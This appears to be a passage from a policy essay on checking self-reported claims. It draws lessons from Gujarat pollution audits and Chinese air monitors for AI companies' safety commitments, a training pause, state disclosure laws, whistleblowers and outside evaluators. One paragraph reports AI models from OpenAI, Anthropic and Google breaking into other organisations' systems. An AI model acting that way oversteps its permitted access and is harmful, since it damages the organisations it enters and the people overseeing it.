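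Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories where the new rules applied, so the false reports were not caused by a few dishonest firms. Low fees explain part of the difference. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, or about $900.

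Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each would have been weak alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the repeat readings. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, and a higher fee without repeat readings would leave auditors free to take side payments. Repeating a fifth of the readings was enough to make habitual lying risky, since an auditor who falsified reports on ten factories had an 89% chance of engineers revisiting at least one. Some evidence from outside the random comparison also suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

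The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest sites, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. Accurate audits would have changed much less if the regulator had not acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

The new system made reports more accurate, but it didn't lead more factories to file. In the first year, 70% of factories under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old ones. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the factories that didn't file had closed or were not eligible.

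### Monitors that report automatically

In China, city officials had an incentive to under-report air pollution. From 2014, the central government replaced their readings with automated ones. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after the switch at 654 monitoring stations. Changing a station's equipment doesn't change the actual pollution, so a sudden rise in reported pollution at the switch suggests that the earlier reports were too low.

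*Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that when monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The estimates showed a rise in more than 70% of the 123 cities, but it was statistically significant in only 33. Under-reporting was therefore widespread, though in most cities that city's data alone could not have proved it.

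The new instruments may have caused part of the jump by reading higher than the old ones. However, an earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Officials' motives explain that pattern more easily than a change of equipment does.

Automation prevents officials from changing a number between the sensor and the report, but it doesn't protect the sensor itself. In 2017 a Chinese court convicted officials in Xi'an who had blocked the air intakes of automated monitors with cotton. A chip that signs its own power readings would have the same weakness, because a signature proves where a reading came from but not that the sensor was measuring the right thing.

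### What AI companies promised and published

Researchers have no independent data to check most of what AI companies report, so studies of the companies' disclosures mostly measure whether they reported something, and rarely whether it was true.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test their models, protect model parameters from theft and publish the models' limitations. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The average for protecting model parameters was 17%, with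 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that complied without saying so would have scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its models well may have good reason not to describe how. High scores are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had released, and a convincing lie would have received full marks.

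Late and missing safety reports pose the same difficulty. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety-test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Both companies had promised the White House reports on all "new significant model public releases". Some people argued that the promise set no deadline, so a late report did not break it. Either way, outsiders spent weeks not knowing whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

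A company can also change a promise, leaving readers who relied on it misinformed even if nobody made a false statement. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define the precautions for its fourth AI safety level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning tests the company had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but did not draw attention to it in the main list of revisions.

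Disclosure has also declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about topics such as training data and training compute.

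Part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies that had never taken part. But some companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, although the indicators for compute had hardly changed. Companies do disclose more when asked. In 2024, when the researchers first requested a report from each developer, the companies that took part each published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. But in 2025 six of the 13 did not prepare a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

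Security incidents are a closer test of honesty, because the victim may have its own evidence. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intruder, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Nine days after that, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found its own models entering three organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. These disclosures were probably broadly accurate. Their timing suggests that a company is more willing to report an incident when somebody else could report it first.

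### A pause that nobody outside can see

If a company says it has not started a training run, no victim or journalist has evidence about whether that is true. This applies to Anthropic's commitment to delay its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027.

Critics doubt both Anthropic's motives and the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for the run to begin, so nobody else can judge whether it kept its word.

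The terms are also loose. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged, in notes to the essay, that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some of the delay. An outside power meter would therefore be little help, since it would detect training whether or not Anthropic had kept its promise. Someone would have to read the records of individual jobs and decide which counted as the postponed run.

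Anthropic made a second promise that is just as hard to check. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and has not said that anyone will check that it waits. Amodei argued similarly in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

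In Anthropic's favour, these promises don't depend on what its rivals do. An analysis from Fudan University describes the company's earlier proposal for a pause, which would have applied only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped at the same time, under effective verification. Anthropic would have given up nothing under that proposal until the others agreed, but it does give something up by postponing a run alone, if the run was really due to start.

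Legal risk is the best reason to believe that the delay was real. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also described a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, gave protection against theft as the reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but the essay published five weeks later added the alignment work and the dates of November and January. The prospectus therefore makes a delay likely, but gives much less support to the details that made the essay news.

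Some of those details would also be risky to invent because hundreds of colleagues would know they were untrue. Amodei wrote that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Inventing the date when the run was due to start would be less risky, since perhaps only a few managers knew it.

Anthropic could make a future pause easier to check, without publishing its plans, by depositing a digital fingerprint of its training schedule before announcing any change. An evaluator could later use the fingerprint to confirm the original start date, but would also need to see the job records until the run began. METR's stay at the company ended on 29 October, before the planned start, so METR could not confirm the pause in its report.

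### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

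New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows the state's attorney general to sue large developers over false statements or missing reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's law is less than a year old and New York's is not yet in force, so there is little enforcement to judge them by.

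The fines are small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so a $1 million fine is about eight minutes of revenue. Under the deterrence condition for inspections, if a false statement gained a company $100 million, a $1 million fine alone would deter the company only if the chance of getting caught were above 99%.

Investors' claims could be far larger. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised about $81 billion. If exposing a false statement lowered the value of those shares by 1%, the buyers would lose about $810 million. With a penalty that large, an 11% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter a lie worth $100 million.

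This protection is limited because investors can recover only losses that the false statement caused. If a company understated a danger to the public, its shareholders might not lose any money. After the shares start trading, investors can also sue over false public statements, such as a chief executive's essay, but they have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A stated plan is even harder to sue over, because a company that starts its run early can say that circumstances changed.

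Penalties for false statements can also lead companies to say less. A developer risks an error by publishing an exact figure, but risks very little by publishing a vague claim or nothing, unless the law requires the figure. In models where lying is penalized, heavier penalties help observers only if disclosers keep disclosing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

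But developers write the frameworks themselves. In a post on Amodei's essay, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". A less cynical reading is that a company has good legal reasons not to make its ambitions legally enforceable. Either way, the ban on misleading claims of compliance applies to the legal document, which may require less than the policy the company prefers to talk about.

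The future of the state laws is also uncertain. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

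### Employees who speak up

Fines and lawsuits deter false statements only if somebody can show that the statements are false, and for a company's internal matters that person is usually an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

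The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them would need some other protection.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the truthfulness of self-reports matters. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating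 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press described both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both versions could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Companies have legitimate secrets, and OpenAI could not let every employee decide which ones to share.

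The dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk, whatever the reason for them. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. In the earlier example of a secret cluster that 500 employees knew about, halving each person's willingness to report it would cut the chance of a report within three years from 78% to 53%.

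Transformer's article recommended guaranteed protection for AI whistleblowers, particularly those who report crimes or extreme risks, because it would make deception more likely to come out. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, proposed that Congress pass legislation to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. A federal law could cover staff outside California. It would help outside evaluators only if it also specified which of them employees may talk to.

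### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can check its practices without waiting for an employee to come forward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and giving them access like that of its own staff. They should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wrote that by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

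Giving an evaluator access to a company's internal records improves on testing a finished model from outside. The evaluator could see unreleased models, failed safety tests and postponed runs, all of which the company can otherwise leave out of its reports. The evaluator could also interview staff and compare their answers with the records.

So far the companies have given less access than they promised. thezvi calls the commitment excellent, but writes that neither company is providing fully employee-like access, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

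Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one person said that "you have to stay on their good side", and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access to models. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can feel this pressure. If a company can refuse to invite it back, an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose the access it needs for its work, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat risked losing a customer.

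From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first state law to do so. Requiring yearly audits would not by itself make them honest. Gujarat's factories had been filing yearly audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and their auditors were still lenient. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies normally do for financial audits, regulators should expect some of the same leniency.

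A regulator could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. A separate team would repeat a random fifth of the checks without warning. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the checks could not compete for the auditors' customers, so they had no business reason to be lenient. For AI, a government laboratory could do this work. IFP has recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models.

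Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Their experiment began with 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories, so an auditor who displeased one factory could work for another. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have only a handful of developers to examine. With three qualified evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite. It might also object that an evaluator had just worked at a competitor. A regulator could reduce both problems by employing some evaluators permanently, so that their income and next assignment did not depend on any developer's goodwill.
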